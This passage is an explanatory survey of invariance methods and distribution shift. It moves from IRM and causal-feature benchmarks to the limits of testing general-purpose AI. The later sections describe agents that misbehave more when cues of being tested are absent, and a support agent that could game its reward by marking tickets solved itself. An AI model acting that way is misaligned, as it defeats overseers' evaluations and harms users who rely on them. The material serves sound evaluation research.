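| Dataset | Ordinary training, chosen on training environments | IRM, chosen on training environments | Ordinary training, chosen on the test environment | IRM, chosen on the test environment |
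|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| Average | 67.0 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

Ordinary training was one point ahead of IRM under the first rule, and the gap was similar under the leave-one-out rule, with 63.8% for ordinary training and 62.9% for IRM. No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average under any rule. Most of IRM's deficit under the first rule came from DomainNet, and the two were nearly tied on the other six datasets. On the wildlife photographs, where the background clearly depends on the environment, IRM's lead of 0.7 points was no larger than its standard error.

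IRM's small lead under the third rule comes entirely from Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues constructed to show the method's strength. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary training.

### Why the selection rule matters

Colored MNIST shows how the choice of settings can cancel the benefit of an invariance method. In the original split, a model that relies on color gets about 85% on held-out data from the training environments, while the best invariant model gets 75%. The first rule therefore rejects the invariant model whenever the search has also produced one that relies on color.

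Holding out a training environment for validation doesn't solve this. Colored MNIST has only three environments, so with one reserved for testing and another for validation, only one remains for training, and IRM needs at least two to compare. In the original split, color also predicts the label in the validation environment, so this selection rule still favors models that use color.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Lacking such a rule is a serious problem for IRM, because its results depend heavily on the weight of the penalty and on when that weight increases during training. If the user needs labels from the new environment to recognize the invariant model, the method can't recover that model in practice.

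Ordinary training in DomainBed beat the best published result on all four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They suspect this was due to the larger network, altered training images and careful tuning, as well as more data on Rotated MNIST. They describe altering images as a way to remove features. For instance, turning some photographs gray makes color a less reliable cue in training. So ordinary training in this comparison also included assumptions about what should stay the same, but the researchers supplied them by hand instead of inferring them from differences between environments.

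Accuracy also doesn't measure invariance directly. Tang and Liu object that whether a method is more accurate than ordinary training depends on the test data, and note that researchers have no generally accepted measure of how invariant a representation is. A method could find more invariant features and still be less accurate than ordinary training, or be more accurate for some other reason.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still describe much the same situation. Yoshida and Slavakis write that IRM and its variants often fail to beat well-tuned ordinary training, but they cite DomainBed for this, so it isn't independent evidence. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, agree that ordinary training frequently wins on realistic benchmarks and give two reasons. The training environments usually don't determine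 which features are invariant, and even when the invariant features are known, they may predict poorly in the particular environment where they are used. DomainBed can't separate these reasons because it tests only whole methods. It also fine-tuned networks that are small by current standards, so its scores are weak evidence about how the methods would compare on today's largest pretrained models.

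### Do causal features transfer better?

One can test the second reason separately by skipping the search and asking experts which features are causes. Nastl and Hardt did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) for 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks, such as whether someone has diabetes, is unemployed, votes, or dies in hospital. The tasks use tabular data, in which each row is usually a person and each column a recorded feature. Fourteen of them come from TableShift, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*.

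Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner:

- A feature is causal if it almost certainly affects the target and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- A feature is arguably causal if it meets that standard, if it affects the target but the target may also affect it, or if an effect on the target is plausible but uncertain.
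- A feature is anticausal if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue for.

In the diabetes task, the environments are groups of people by race. The causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, current smoking and diet are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can also change them. The anticausal features include high blood pressure, heart disease and current health insurance. The table shows the number of features in each category for six of the tasks, with the causal features also counted as arguably causal.

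| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anticausal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

They trained about 42,000 models of many types on these sets of features. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in the training environments and the new ones, up to the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and models that used only the causal features did worst. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

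The causal models didn't lose less accuracy in new environments either. In seven tasks they lost significantly more than the all-feature models. They had a smaller drop in only one task, hospital mortality, because they always predicted the more common answer.

The drop in accuracy is an imperfect test of invariance, because it can change even when the relation between features and target doesn't. Suppose a rule is right for 90% of younger patients and 60% of older ones in every hospital. Its accuracy is 84% in a hospital where a fifth of the patients are older, and 72% in one where three fifths are. Comparing the models' accuracy in the new environment avoids this problem, and the all-feature models were more accurate there.

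Five tasks included anticausal features, which are effects of the target. Adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks, even though models that used only anticausal features did no better in the training environments than always giving the same answer. In two of the tasks, those models did extremely badly in the new environment.

DomainBed left open whether IRM's only problem is that it fails to find the causal features. If it were, features chosen by experts should have beaten the full set, but they didn't. The methods also have trouble finding causal features. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) identified at least one cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods could run on eight tasks, and none did better than a standard model trained on the arguably causal features.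 However, Nastl and Hardt chose each method's settings by accuracy in the training environments, which puts invariance methods at a disadvantage, as explained above.

### Were these the right features?

The invariance theorems cover the complete set of direct causes. Nastl and Hardt's criteria require only that a feature affect the target, so they also admit indirect causes. Education, for example, probably affects diabetes mainly through factors such as diet, weight and medical care, so its relation to the disease can differ between groups. The causal set may also omit direct causes. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge this, calling both of their sets approximations of the true causal parents, limited to the features that the datasets record.

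They tested how much the result depends on which features they classified as causal. Removing any single feature from the causal set never produced a model that beat the one trained on all features, except in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student answers a question correctly. They also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, and again only ASSISTments had subsets that did significantly better than the full set. All of those subsets left out the skill the question tests, which is clearly a cause of whether the student answers correctly, so the exception isn't evidence in favor of causal features. These checks make it unlikely that a single misclassified feature explains the result, but they don't show what would happen if the datasets recorded the missing causes.

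Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the supposedly causal features weren't stable. They examined Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each feature's relation to the target changes between environments, for three tasks in which the all-feature models had the largest advantage. Nastl and Hardt had classed many of the features with the largest changes as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task and age in a public health insurance task. The relation hardly changed for many features outside the causal sets. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or unmeasured variables affected both the features and the target.

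Measurements that consider one feature at a time can also change when the relation between the target and all its causes together is fixed. Suppose income depends on schooling and local wages in the same way everywhere. If well-educated people live mostly in high-wage areas in one state but not in another, the relation between schooling and income differs between the states when wages are left out. The measurements therefore show that these features are unreliable individually, but not that the classification was wrong.

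Measurement error is a further problem. Machlanski and colleagues point out that a noisily recorded cause may predict worse than a cleanly recorded effect. Noise can also make the relation to a true cause unstable. Suppose Y equals a cause X plus noise, and a survey records X with an error of variance 1. The best coefficient on the recorded value is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + 1)

which is 0.5 where X has variance 1 and 0.8 where it has variance 4. The mechanism is the same in both places, but no predictor based on the recorded value is the best one in both.

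All these objections explain why the causal features did badly without contradicting the theory, but they also make the theory harder to use. If experts who consult the medical literature can't assemble a set of stable causal features from standard health and census records, most users of such records probably can't either. Nastl and Hardt similarly conclude that their results don't contradict the theorems but suggest that typical tabular data rarely meet the assumptions, so it is up to proponents of causal methods to provide real datasets where the methods succeed.

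### How strong does the change have to be?

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a small simulation with one causal feature x and a group of other features r:

Y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise with variance 1

The value of s was 1 in training. A regression on all the features performed best when s was also 1 in the test, but a regression on x alone performed best when s was −1.

To calculate the errors between these extremes, suppose that x and r are independent with mean zero, that b·r has variance v, and that training data are unlimited. The squared test error is 1 + (1 − s)²·v for the regression on all the features and 1 + s²·v for the regression on x alone. With v = 1, this gives the following errors.

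| Value of s in the test | Error with all features | Error with x only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (relation disappears) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (relation reverses) | 5 | 2 |

The features in r can lose up to half of their influence before a model does better without them. If the equation is read literally, r is also a cause of Y, and the change in s is a change in the target's mechanism. The simulation is therefore about stable and unstable features, which need not be causes and non-causes respectively.

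Nastl and Hardt reach the same conclusion from their own simulations, where causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. The two sides therefore agree that using all features works better under a mild shift, but they disagree about what the benchmarks show. Machlanski and colleagues argue that the non-causal features in these datasets barely changed, so the datasets never tested the protection that causal features are supposed to offer. As an example of the kind of shift a fair test needs, they cite a condition from Salaudeen and colleagues (2024) that concerns whether the environment-dependent correlation reverses between training and test.

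This defense is plausible, and it also applies to DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in six of their seven datasets the environment changes how the images look, but probably not which label belongs to an image. Colored MNIST is the exception, and it is the only dataset where IRM had a large advantage under any rule. But if the defense is right, the natural environments in these collections, such as states, hospitals, demographic groups and camera locations, seldom produce strong reversals. Someone who deploys a model in an environment like these would do better with ordinary training.

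Causal methods might still do better in particular applications. Nastl and Hardt cite earlier research suggesting that these methods help predict deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical record system. A new record system is similar to the new river gauge because it changes how staff record information about patients without changing the patients' illnesses. Nastl and Hardt also mention promising results by Salaudeen and Koyejo on the wildlife photographs and on a version of PACS with misleading cues.

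### How often the relation itself changes

Covariate shift and a change in the target's relation to the inputs call for different responses, so it matters how common each is. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations, and found that changes in the distribution of the target given the inputs were the most prevalent kind. Such a change was the main reason for the drop in 80% of the 169 pairs of training and test populations where performance fell significantly. The share among all shifts could be lower, because this figure excludes pairs with little or no drop.

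Images seem to differ from tabular data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift is prevalent in computer vision because people label images consistently, whereas in tabular data the relation between inputs and labels often changes because of missing variables and hidden confounders.

This contrast helps explain why invariance methods rarely beat ordinary training. In labeled photographs, the relation between features and target is already stable, so IRM adds little. In tabular data the relation does change, which is the problem these methods are meant to solve. But if it changes because the tables leave out important causes, there may be no set of recorded features whose relation to the target is stable. The methods work best when the recorded features include both the stable causes and some misleading effects.

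A changed relation also doesn't prove that a mechanism has changed, since a shift in an unrecorded cause can have the same effect. Both Liu and colleagues' percentages and Machlanski and colleagues' reading of the income data fit either explanation. The distinction matters because recording more variables can solve the problem if an unrecorded cause has shifted, but not if the mechanism has changed.

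### Replicated experiments

Experiments repeated at several laboratories give a cleaner measurement, because the laboratories try to keep everything the same. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analyzed two such projects from the social sciences, with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. One hypothesis was that people choose differently depending on whether a question describes the options as gains or losses. Each site ran a randomized experiment or a paired comparison by the same protocol, and recorded participants' characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology.

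Jin and colleagues took one site as the source and another as the target. They used all the data from the source but only the participants' characteristics from the target, and calculated an interval that should contain the target site's result with a stated probability. They then checked how often the interval contained that result.

Intervals that assumed no difference between sites contained the result too rarely. Reweighting the source's participants to match those at the target, the standard correction for covariate shift, did not fix this. So the distribution of outcomes given the recorded characteristics varied from site to site, even among laboratories that deliberately copied one another. Jin and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of welfare-to-work programs, in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

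More encouragingly, Jin and colleagues found that the remaining change, in outcomes given characteristics, was often smaller than the change in the characteristics themselves when both were put on a common standardized scale. This is useful because a researcher can measure the change in characteristics before knowing any outcomes at the new site. Intervals that used it as an upper limit on the change in outcomes given characteristics contained the results about as often as they should. Intervals that allowed for the worst possible change also did, but they were much wider.

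They explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random influences make the sites differ. The model fits careful replications, where nothing makes the sites differ in a particular direction. They don't expect it to hold if, say, one study recruits university students and another recruits middle-aged people. The data also concern average treatment effects, not predictions for individuals, so they don't indicate how IRM or ICP would perform.

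Exact invariance is too strong an assumption for such sites, and unlimited change is too pessimistic. Methods with an adjustable level of protection, such as anchor regression, suit these sites better than a strict search for invariant features. But users of anchor regression still have to specify how large the next change will be. The two replication projects suggest that measurable changes in the inputs could guide that choice.

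### Features that the last layer misuses

Another possible reason IRM doesn't beat ordinary training is that an ordinary network already computes the stable features along with the unstable ones, but combines them badly in its last layer. If so, one could keep the network and refit the last layer on suitable data instead of using an elaborate training objective.

The river example shows how this would work. Suppose that ordinary training has produced a representation with two features, the rain and the gauge reading, and a last layer that relies almost entirely on the gauge. What a refit produces depends on the data:

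- On data from the calm region with the ordinary gauge, the coefficients are 1/11 on rain and 10/11 on the gauge, so the rule still fails if an engineer reverses the gauge.
- On an equal mixture of ordinary and reversed gauges, the gauge's relation to the river cancels out, and the refit gives the rain rule with an error of 10.
- On data with only reversed gauges, the refit gives 1/11 on rain and −10/11 on the gauge, and the error is 0.91.

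A representation that keeps only the rain, as IRM intends, can never do better than 10 in this region. Discarding an environment-dependent feature can therefore make predictions worse when labels from the new environment are available, because the feature may still be informative after its relation to the target has changed.

The DomainBed and tabular results neither confirm nor rule out this explanation, because they report the accuracy of complete models, which could be the same if ordinary networks lacked the stable features. To test it, one would need to freeze the network, refit only the last layer on labeled data where the misleading relation is absent, and see whether accuracy recovers. If the network lacked the stable features, refitting would not help. For the mixture of gauges, getting such data requires knowing which feature is misleading, or at least having examples in which it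 misleads.

### When a few labels are available

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that some of their own datasets were realistic, because anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some labeled cartoons. Kostin and colleagues ask whether causal knowledge still helps in that situation. They assume a linear regression, plenty of data from the old environment, and n labeled examples from the new one.

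In one example, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The old and new populations have different skin tones, which changes one of the symptoms, and nobody knows whether the other has changed. A model can safely use the causes alone. Adding the second symptom would make it more accurate if that symptom has not changed. The labeled examples help choose between these two models.

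With d inputs, a regression fitted only to the n new examples has an excess error proportional to d/n. Choosing among k candidate models from the old environment by their error on the new examples adds up to about √(log k / n) to the error of the best candidate. More careful methods reduce this to about log k / n. Ignoring constant factors, with 50 inputs, 200 labeled examples and 10 candidates, the regression's excess error is 0.25, while choosing a candidate adds 0.11, or 0.01 with the more careful methods. If the user has no causal knowledge and treats all 2⁵⁰ subsets of the inputs as candidates, choosing the one with the lowest error adds 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 from ignoring the old data.

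Kostin and colleagues' procedure has three steps:

1. Train one model for each candidate set of inputs on the old data.
2. Fit a regression to half of the new examples, and drop every candidate whose predictions are too far from it. If none is left, use this regression. This step protects against candidates that would do worse than starting afresh.
3. Combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average using the other half of the new examples, drop those too far from the average, and repeat until none or all of the candidates drop out.

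The procedure finds the best candidate if that candidate's error in the new environment is smaller than every other candidate's by more than about log k / n. Kostin and colleagues also prove that no procedure can reliably benefit from a smaller gap, even with unlimited data from the old environments. In linear causal models, larger changes between environments produce larger gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful after a strong change.

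In the river example, the errors of the rain rule and the two-input rule differ so much after the gauge is reversed that a handful of river levels would be enough to tell which rule to use. If a faulty gauge instead responds to the river about 31% as strongly as before, both rules have an error of 10. No amount of new data would then show that one rule is better, but either choice gives the same error.

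## What would have to stay fixed in a general-purpose AI?

The methods described so far predict something in the world, such as a river's level or a patient's diagnosis. With a general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot or a software agent built on a language model, developers also need to predict how the AI will behave once people use it. They test it before release and hope that the results carry over. This is out-of-distribution transfer too, so something has to stay the same between testing and use.

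The input x is now the model's whole context, including its standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results. The target y is either the model's output or a judgment of whether that output is acceptable. Testing and deployment are two environments, each with its own distribution of contexts.

The choice of target matters because whether an output is acceptable can depend on facts outside the context. A command that deletes a database is harmless in a test that runs on a copy, but it could ruin a company if the database is live. The model may receive the same text and give the same output in both cases. The missing fact then acts like the unobserved cause in Zuo and Wang's formula, and the share of acceptable outputs can differ between environments even though the model behaves identically.

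*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a 2026 paper about tests in which people try to provoke harmful behavior, lists three requirements for such an evaluation: enough tests to distinguish a real difference from sampling noise, test inputs that represent deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the particular inputs tested. The first is the easiest to meet. If 3,000 tests produce no bad action, a rate above about 0.1% is unlikely, at least for contexts drawn in the same way.

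Deployment is harder to represent. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), a probability distribution over all possible inputs isn't necessarily a justified model of how people will use a chatbot. The conversation so far also doesn't determine what the user will type next. The evaluator has to say which population or process the tests represent and why it suits the intended use.

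### Frozen weights

The most certain invariance comes from the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Together with the sampling settings, the weights determine the probability of every output given the whole context, apart from tiny numerical differences between computers. Unless someone changes the weights or settings, these probabilities are the same in testing and deployment, which is exact covariate shift. A developer can check that this holds by comparing the tested and deployed weights.

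But this invariance transfers almost nothing without support overlap. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of 100 tokens is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Most possible prompts are gibberish, but if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible prompts of 100 tokens. If a billion people each sent one prompt a second for a century, they would send about 3 × 10¹⁸. Apart from short, common messages such as greetings, a deployed model will almost never receive a context that its developer tested.

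An evaluator could formally guarantee overlap by drawing test prompts from a distribution that gives every possible prompt some tiny probability, but no feasible number of tests would then give a useful estimate.

So frozen weights guarantee that the model will give the same probabilities when a context is repeated, but not that it will respond well to a new one. A fixed function could behave well in every context dated before 2030 and badly in every later one. The same problem arises in the example of rainfall above 100 millimetres. Similar contexts often get similar outputs, but relying on this requires an assumption about the function's shape that freezing the weights doesn't justify.

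Further training breaks the invariance because it changes the mechanism that produces the output. The old test results are then evidence about the new model only to the extent that the update did not change the relevant behavior. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that an AI doing novel science has to learn new facts and skills, so its capabilities will change. Storing what it learns in its weights changes its mechanism, while storing it in notes that it rereads keeps the mechanism the same but moves the contexts away from those in the tests.

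### A rule for each kind of situation

Evaluators can make test and deployment contexts overlap by describing them coarsely. For example, they might group all the contexts in which a software agent finds a password it has no permission to use. A test suite can cover a few hundred descriptions like this. Evaluators then assume that, among contexts that fit the same description, the model misbehaves equally often in testing and deployment.

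This fails if the description omits something that affects the model's behavior and is more common in some environments than others. Suppose some contexts contain a cue suggesting a test, such as made-up company names or unusually tidy files, and the agent uses the password 0.1% of the time when the cue is present and 5% of the time when it is absent.

| | Cue present | Cue absent | Overall rate of the bad action |
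|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of the bad action | 0.1% | 5% | |
| Share of test contexts | 95% | 5% | 0.35% |
| Share of deployment contexts | 20% | 80% | 4.0% |

The overall rates are averages of the two rates, weighted by how common the cue is:

testing: 0.95 · 0.1% + 0.05 · 5% = 0.345%

deployment: 0.20 · 0.1% + 0.80 · 5% = 4.02%

The agent misbehaves almost twelve times as often in deployment as in testing, although its weights and its response to the cue are the same in both. It might have learned careful habits from training examples that happened to look like tests, so it need not be hiding anything.

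An evaluator who knows about the cue can correct the estimate by measuring the rate separately with and without the cue. Weighting the two test rates by how often each case occurs in deployment gives 4.02%. This is the same calculation as Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula, with the cue in place of age.

The repair needs enough tests without the cue. Out of 1,000 tests, only 50 would lack it. If the bad action occurs in 5% of tests without the cue, there is about an 8% chance that none of those 50 would show it. With 10,000 tests, 500 would lack the cue, and the estimate of the 5% rate would typically be off by about one percentage point. Removing the cue from half of the 1,000 tests also gives 500 without it, and avoids running 9,000 more.

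### When nobody knows the cue

An evaluator who doesn't know the cue can still compare test suites to detect that the coarse description leaves something out. A suite in which half the contexts contain the cue would give a rate of 2.55%, while the original suite gives 0.35%. This difference doesn't identify what is missing. Agreement between suites is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because suites written by the same people may share the same cues. With few suites, a description can also look stable by coincidence, as happened with invariant risk minimization when there were too few environments.

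If every test contains the cue, more tests of the same kind won't help. An agent that misbehaves 0.1% of the time everywhere would produce the same results as the one in the example. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows more generally that a finite set of tests may be unable to single out one hypothesis about a model's alignment. This can happen when the model's behavior depends on information correlated with being evaluated, and some of the hypotheses under consideration agree on every tested interaction but disagree elsewhere. The result limits what behavioral tests alone can establish, but it doesn't show how likely the bad hypotheses are.

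There is also a cruder guarantee that doesn't require identifying the cue. Divide contexts into kinds z, where the model misbehaves at rate r(z), and let p(z) and q(z) be the shares of each kind in testing and deployment. If no kind is more than k times as common in deployment as in testing, then

deployment rate = Σ q(z) · r(z) ≤ k · Σ p(z) · r(z) = k · test rate

In the example, contexts without the cue are 16 times as common in deployment as in testing, so the deployment rate is at most 16 × 0.345%, or 5.5%. The true rate is 4.0%. The guarantee requires a value for k, which is hard to estimate without knowing which differences matter. If testing leaves out a kind of context completely, k is infinite.

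### A stable goal

We often predict what people will do from their goals. If someone wants to catch a train and the bus is late, they will probably take a taxi, even if we have never seen them do so. If an AI pursued a fixed goal in the same way, knowing the goal would let us predict its behavior in situations nobody had tested.

The goal is hard to identify. "Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe" argues that training on external behavior specifies goals very imprecisely, because many goals fit the same behavior. For example, suppose a support agent earns reward for each ticket that a customer marks as solved. As long as customers mark only the problems the agent solved, it would act the same in training whether its goal was to help customers or to get tickets marked as solved. The two goals lead to different actions once the agent can mark tickets itself.

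Even knowing an AI's goal may not be enough to predict its decisions in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can infer about an AI's decisions after an intervention. It assumes that the AI behaves as if it chooses the action with the highest expected value according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the AI's decisions in the training environment.

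Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to maximize recoveries. Some patients will also start taking a second drug that gives everyone who takes it healthy blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that make the same predictions on all the training data but different predictions about the effect of this drug.

| | Recover with A | Recover with B |
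|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI that had learned the first model would choose B, and one that had learned the second would choose A. The training data can't distinguish the two models, because only 40% of patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with. All of these patients recover with B and half of them with A, but the data don't show how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were healthy. With the second drug, the recovery rate could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% for B and from 20% to 80% for A.

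Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in such cases. Here, the observer can rule out A if

P(healthy, recovers with B) − P(healthy, recovers with A) > P(not healthy)

where "healthy" means having healthy blood pressure without the drug. The left side is 20% and the right side is 60%, so the condition fails. If 95% of patients already had healthy blood pressure and responded to the treatments in the same way, the left side would be 47.5% and the right side 5%, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. Predictions from behavior are therefore safer when the new situation was already common in training.

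They also show that if the AI learns that some mechanism has changed but not how, an observer can't rule out any decision. Data from several environments narrow the range of possible decisions, and data about the inputs after the change can too. The range widens if the AI pursues a proxy for recovery. Suppose the proxy registers success for at least 90% of patients who recover. The smallest possible advantage of B over A in the AI's own estimate then falls from −40 to −64 percentage points. With no known relation between the proxy and recovery, it falls to −100, so the data provide no information.

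A fixed goal predicts an AI's behavior only in combination with its model of the world. Behavioral tests in more environments can narrow down both the goal and the model, but they can't confirm the goal separately.

### What interpretability would have to show

Interpretability researchers look for the parts of a network that produce a behavior, often called circuits or features. Unlike economists and biologists, they can read and change every number in the system they study. A feature that controlled refusals of harmful requests in every context would be like a causal parent that they could measure directly.

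The weights fix the arithmetic of a circuit, but the values that enter it depend on the context. Suppose a network refuses whenever an internal "harm" feature is high. Even if this rule holds in every context, the network could still comply with a harmful request whose unusual wording doesn't raise the feature. A claim about transfer therefore has to cover both how the context affects the feature and how the feature affects the behavior.

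*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what evidence such claims need. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations, may predict refusals accurately, but that doesn't show that the activations cause refusals, because an earlier layer could affect both. Changing the activations and seeing the refusal rate change does show an effect, but only for the prompts tested.

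Showing that a feature is enough to cause a behavior doesn't show that it is necessary. Suppose a network refuses when either of two features is high, one for the names of weapons and one for a hostile tone. A researcher who raises the weapon feature will see more refusals and could mistake it for the whole refusal mechanism, even though the network also refuses hostile requests that mention no weapon. A new context could disable one feature and leave the other working.

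A feature may also not be what its label suggests. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Joshi and colleagues point out that several different sets can do this about equally well. If honest answers in the test data are always formal, a feature for formality would be hard to tell from one for honesty, and a researcher might label it "honesty". The mistake would appear only when the model gave a casual answer. The remedy is data in which honesty and formality vary separately, just as invariant causal prediction needs environments that differ in the right ways.

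Finally, the researcher has to show that the result also holds where the model will be deployed. Joshi and colleagues propose, as an open research question, using the theory of transportability to predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit should work on. They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this to unsettled terminology and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

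Neel Nanda and colleagues take a more pragmatic view. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose test tasks where success would indicate progress toward the ultimate goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. Whether a method has found the network's true structure then matters less. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if the method relies on something that also matters outside that task.

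This reply is convincing for transfer, since a test task is another environment. But Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that the strongest evidence, about what a model would have done on the same prompt after a different intervention, is exceptionally difficult to get. A developer deciding on a release this month may have only the pragmatic evidence.

### A learned causal model of the world

Another candidate for what stays fixed is the AI's knowledge of how the world works. An agent that had learned the right causal model could work out the effects of a change it had never encountered. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent needs such a model to do well after a large enough range of changes.

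They consider an agent that makes a decision to maximize a known utility, which is a numerical score for each outcome. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy:

δ = (expected utility of the best policy) − (expected utility of the agent's policy)

The changes are local interventions, which alter the value of a variable without reference to the other variables, for example by fixing it at a constant. They also include random mixtures of such interventions. The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies. The theorem has two parts:

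- If the agent's policy is optimal under all of these changes, the policy determines the complete causal model of the variables that affect its utility, including the direction of each cause.
- If the regret is at most δ, the policy determines an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

The theorem holds for almost all tasks that meet two conditions. The agent's decision must not influence the variables on which its utility depends, and the best policy must depend on the environment.

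The proof recovers the model by finding where the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent controls a floodgate that protects a town but doesn't affect the river's level. Closing the gate scores 1 point more than leaving it open if the river is high, and 1 point less if the river is low. The agent can't see the river. An evaluator wants to find h, the probability of a high river implied by the agent's policy when someone causes heavy rain by cloud seeding.

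The evaluator tells the agent that heavy rain will be caused with probability p, and that otherwise engineers will hold the river low. The expected advantage of closing the gate is

p · (2h − 1) − (1 − p) = 2ph − 1

which is zero at p = 1/(2h). If the agent starts closing the gate when p reaches 0.625, then h is 0.8. If its regret may be as large as 0.1 points, it could switch a little too early or too late, and h is only known to lie between 0.72 and 0.88.

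Interventions on other variables reveal the causal direction. Suppose engineers fix the river gauge at a high reading and tell the agent. If the agent still treated the reading as a sign of a high river, it would close the gate too often and have high regret. To keep its regret low, its policy has to reflect that the river affects the gauge and not the other way around.

This theorem concerns the agent's competence, because it takes the utility as given. An agent that wanted to flood the town would have the opposite payoffs, so its expected advantage from closing the gate would be 1 − 2ph. This is zero at the same value of p, so the evaluator would infer the same h from its switching point. Both agents need the same causal model, though they use it for opposite purposes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that someone with the causal model can find the best policy for any utility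 that depends on the environment's variables. A better causal model therefore makes an agent better at pursuing any such goal.

The theorem also doesn't show that any particular AI will transfer. Its premise is that the agent already does well under all the changes, and its conclusion is that the agent must have learned a causal model. An evaluator can't observe performance under every change, and so can't confirm that the premise holds for a given AI.

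Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, which include most of what software agents do. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a paper that came after theirs, titled "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation". Mediation here means that the decision affects the utility through the environment.

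The sequel covers agents that act repeatedly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal made of up to n steps and acts in a fixed, fully observed environment. Its probability of reaching any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. They prove that the agent's policy then determines the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

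√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 50% and δ = 10%, the bound is 11 percentage points for goals of 50 steps and 3 for goals of 500 steps. In the proof, the agent receives goals that it can achieve in either of two ways, and its choice shows which is more likely to work. The policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may provide no information about these probabilities.

Richens and colleagues' theorem also takes the goal as an input, using it with the policy to find the world model. They compare this with planning, which uses the goal and the world model to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the policy and the world model to find the goal. They note that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a goal only from optimal behavior in several environments.

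Their method could still help with the medical AI, where the observer knows the goal but not the AI's causal model. If we assume the agent is close to optimal according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, even where the model is wrong. However, the theorem covers transition probabilities in a fixed environment, and these probabilities don't always determine the causal relations between variables that change at the same time. An agent needs more causal knowledge to do well after the environment changes than to do well on new goals.

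### Is invariance a good reason to trust an AI?

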